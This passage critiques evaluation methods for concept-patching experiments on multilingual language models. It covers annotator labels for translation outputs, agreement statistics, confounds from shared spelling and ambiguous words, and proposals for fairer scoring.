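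Without the patch, the model can also translate "pollution" correctly by copying it, whereas with the patch it has to find the English word from the concept. Shared spelling lowers the French-English baseline for homographs and raises it for words that match in both form and meaning, so it could increase or decrease the overall gain. When the model translates from French into Chinese or Russian, copying can only lower the baseline.

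### Labelling the answers by hand

Exact matching cannot distinguish these cases, so native speakers labelled the outputs of the averaged patches, with one annotator for each output language. The scheme has nine labels, of which the first is automatic:

| Label | Meaning | Expected word → output |
|---|---|---|
| T | Exact match | poverty → poverty |
| TS | Synonym | outlander → foreigner |
| FS | Differs in one aspect of grammar from the expected word or a synonym | outlander → foreigners |
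| FHE | More general term | liquor → drink |
| FHO | More specific term | insect → honeybee |
| FR | Another member of the same category | skirt → dress |
| FU | Untranslated | culture → cultura |
| FC | Conceptually similar | archer → arrow |
| F | Wrong | aunt → sheep |

Each output gets one label. If two labels could apply, a fixed priority order decides between them, and F applies only if no other label fits. The researchers count T and TS as correct and the six labels from FS to FC as partly correct.

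To check the labels, all three annotators worked on the same 120 English outputs. The sample left out exact matches and included only 20 wrong answers, which are usually the easiest to label, so it concentrated on harder cases. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between two annotators, averaged over all pairs, and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The result was 0.63, which the researchers describe as good agreement. If the eight remaining labels were about equally common, $P_e$ would be about 0.13, and two annotators would have agreed on roughly 68 per cent of the outputs.

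This is enough to establish broad patterns, but small differences between similar labels are uncertain. The boundary between a synonym and a related word matters most, because it determines whether an answer counts as correct. The check covered only English outputs. The Chinese and Russian labels come from one annotator each, and the Russian annotator labelled outputs for only 111 of the 256 concepts.

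In all language settings, partly correct answers were more common than wrong ones, and the share of wrong answers stayed mostly stable or fell during training. Körner and colleagues take this as evidence that the averaged states contain information about meaning and grammar before they can induce the expected word. Overly general answers were more common than overly specific ones, which fits their expectation that a poorly aligned state leads to a general term. The mix of labels varied with the output language, but they saw no clear pattern by input language.

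In the last tenth of training, exact matches increased while the share of synonyms stayed stable. The researchers suggest that translations aligned across many languages made the concept representations more specific. However, the rest of the training data changed at the same time. English fell from 50 to 32.5 per cent of the data, while high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, rose from 9 to 34.4 per cent. The high-quality text might also have taught the model more precise vocabulary, so the translations are only one possible cause.

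The scheme has no label for answers that give the target prompt's own concept. If the patch should induce "curtain" and the model outputs the target prompt's word, "triumph", the scheme marks the answer wrong, just as it would gibberish. Counting such answers separately would show how often the patch failed to override the target prompt's word.

### Common and rare words

With the averaged patch, the model was also more likely to give the expected word instead of a synonym when the expected word was common. Körner and colleagues, who estimated word frequency from English fastText word vectors, attribute this to the relative frequency of the two words. "Foreigner" is far more common than "outlander", so a model given only the concept will tend to choose it. The tendency was less clear in ordinary translation, perhaps because the input word can suggest a particular translation.

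Patching causes extra errors on rare concepts when the input is French or Spanish. Körner and colleagues attribute these errors partly to poor alignment, but spelling could also contribute. Many rare English nouns are spelled similarly in French and Spanish: "acetylcholine" is "acétylcholine" in French and "acetilcolina" in Spanish. An unpatched model can nearly copy such a word even if it knows little about the substance. A patched model has to produce the word from its meaning, without the French or Spanish spelling to help, so it might make some of the extra errors even if the concept itself transfers well.

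To test this, a researcher could group the rare concepts by how closely the input word's spelling resembles the English word's. The losses should be concentrated among similarly spelled words if spelling is responsible, but should also appear among differently spelled words if poor alignment is responsible.

### What a gain is evidence of

Without context, "avocat" has more than one correct translation, and the unpatched model gives one of them. The patched model has more information, because its state comes from other languages' words for attorney. Scoring both runs against "attorney" therefore rewards the patched run for information that the researcher supplied. A better score does not show that the model has become better at translating "avocat", which it never sees in the patched run.

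The result can still be good evidence that the patch worked. If the correct answer to the target prompt is "triumph" and the patched model outputs "attorney", the patch has determined the concept in the output. Choosing the right sense of "avocat" is further evidence that the inserted state specifies a meaning. These conclusions depend on the comparison with the unpatched target run, so they would hold even if the unpatched model had also translated "avocat" as "attorney", leaving no gain over the baseline.

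A small net improvement can disappear when the scoring changes. In the earlier hypothetical test of 256 concepts, the model translated 154 correctly without a patch and 164 with one, after gaining 20 and losing 10. Suppose that in nine of the 20 gains the unpatched answer was another valid sense of the word, and in four it was a correct loanword or synonym. Rescoring the same outputs to accept those 13 answers would raise the baseline to 167 and change the net improvement from +3.9 to −1.2 percentage points.

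### Fairer comparisons

These findings suggest several further checks, which Körner and colleagues do not report. One is to score homographs, ambiguous words, and words with matching form and meaning separately from the rest. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) shows one way to build these lists. For Dutch and English, the researchers combined existing lists with their own labels for words found in both languages, which gave 2,806 "friends", which share form and meaning, and 511 "false friends", which share only form. Their vocabulary experiments excluded words that are both, such as "monster", which in Dutch can mean a monster or a sample. French "tour" would also need to be excluded, because it can mean a tour but has other meanings too.

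Scoring each category separately can reveal large differences within an overall result. In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025), researchers asked models to classify pairs of words from two languages. BLOOMZ correctly classified 90 per cent of homographs, but only 21.9 per cent of cognates (related words with similar form and meaning) and 9.8 per cent of other pairs, perhaps because it favoured one answer. Llama 2 did worse on homographs (55.1 per cent) than on cognates (83 per cent).

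For concept patching, the most informative group would be words with one common meaning and a different spelling in each language, because a gain in this group could not come from choosing another sense or avoiding a homograph. Feucht and colleagues partly isolated this group in their word-list tasks by excluding pairs whose two words begin with the same token. This removes many cases where copying would be scored as correct, but it leaves ambiguous words such as "femme".

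Another check is to accept every valid sense in the unpatched run. The patched run needs a stricter rule, because its purpose is to induce one particular concept:

$$\text{Unpatched: } \hat{y}_i \in V(x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Patched: } \hat{y}_i \in V(C_i)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, $V(x_i)$ contains all valid translations of the input word, and $V(C_i)$ contains all words for the source concept in the output language. For "avocat", $V(x_i)$ includes "attorney", "lawyer" and "avocado", while $V(C_i)$ includes only "attorney" and "lawyer". If the patched model answers "avocado", the translation is valid, but the patch has failed to induce the intended concept.

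The first rule is more lenient, so subtracting one score from the other would favour the baseline for ambiguous words. Words with a single sense avoid this problem because both rules accept the same answers for them. The lists would also have to be reliable, like the hand-checked ones that Körner, Matveev and colleagues compiled.

Annotators could also label the unpatched outputs by the same scheme, without knowing which run each output came from. This would show whether patching reduces outright errors or mainly turns synonyms and other near misses into exact matches. The scheme would need an extra label for valid translations of another sense of the source word, because it would currently count "avocado" for "attorney" as wrong, just as it would "sheep" for "aunt".
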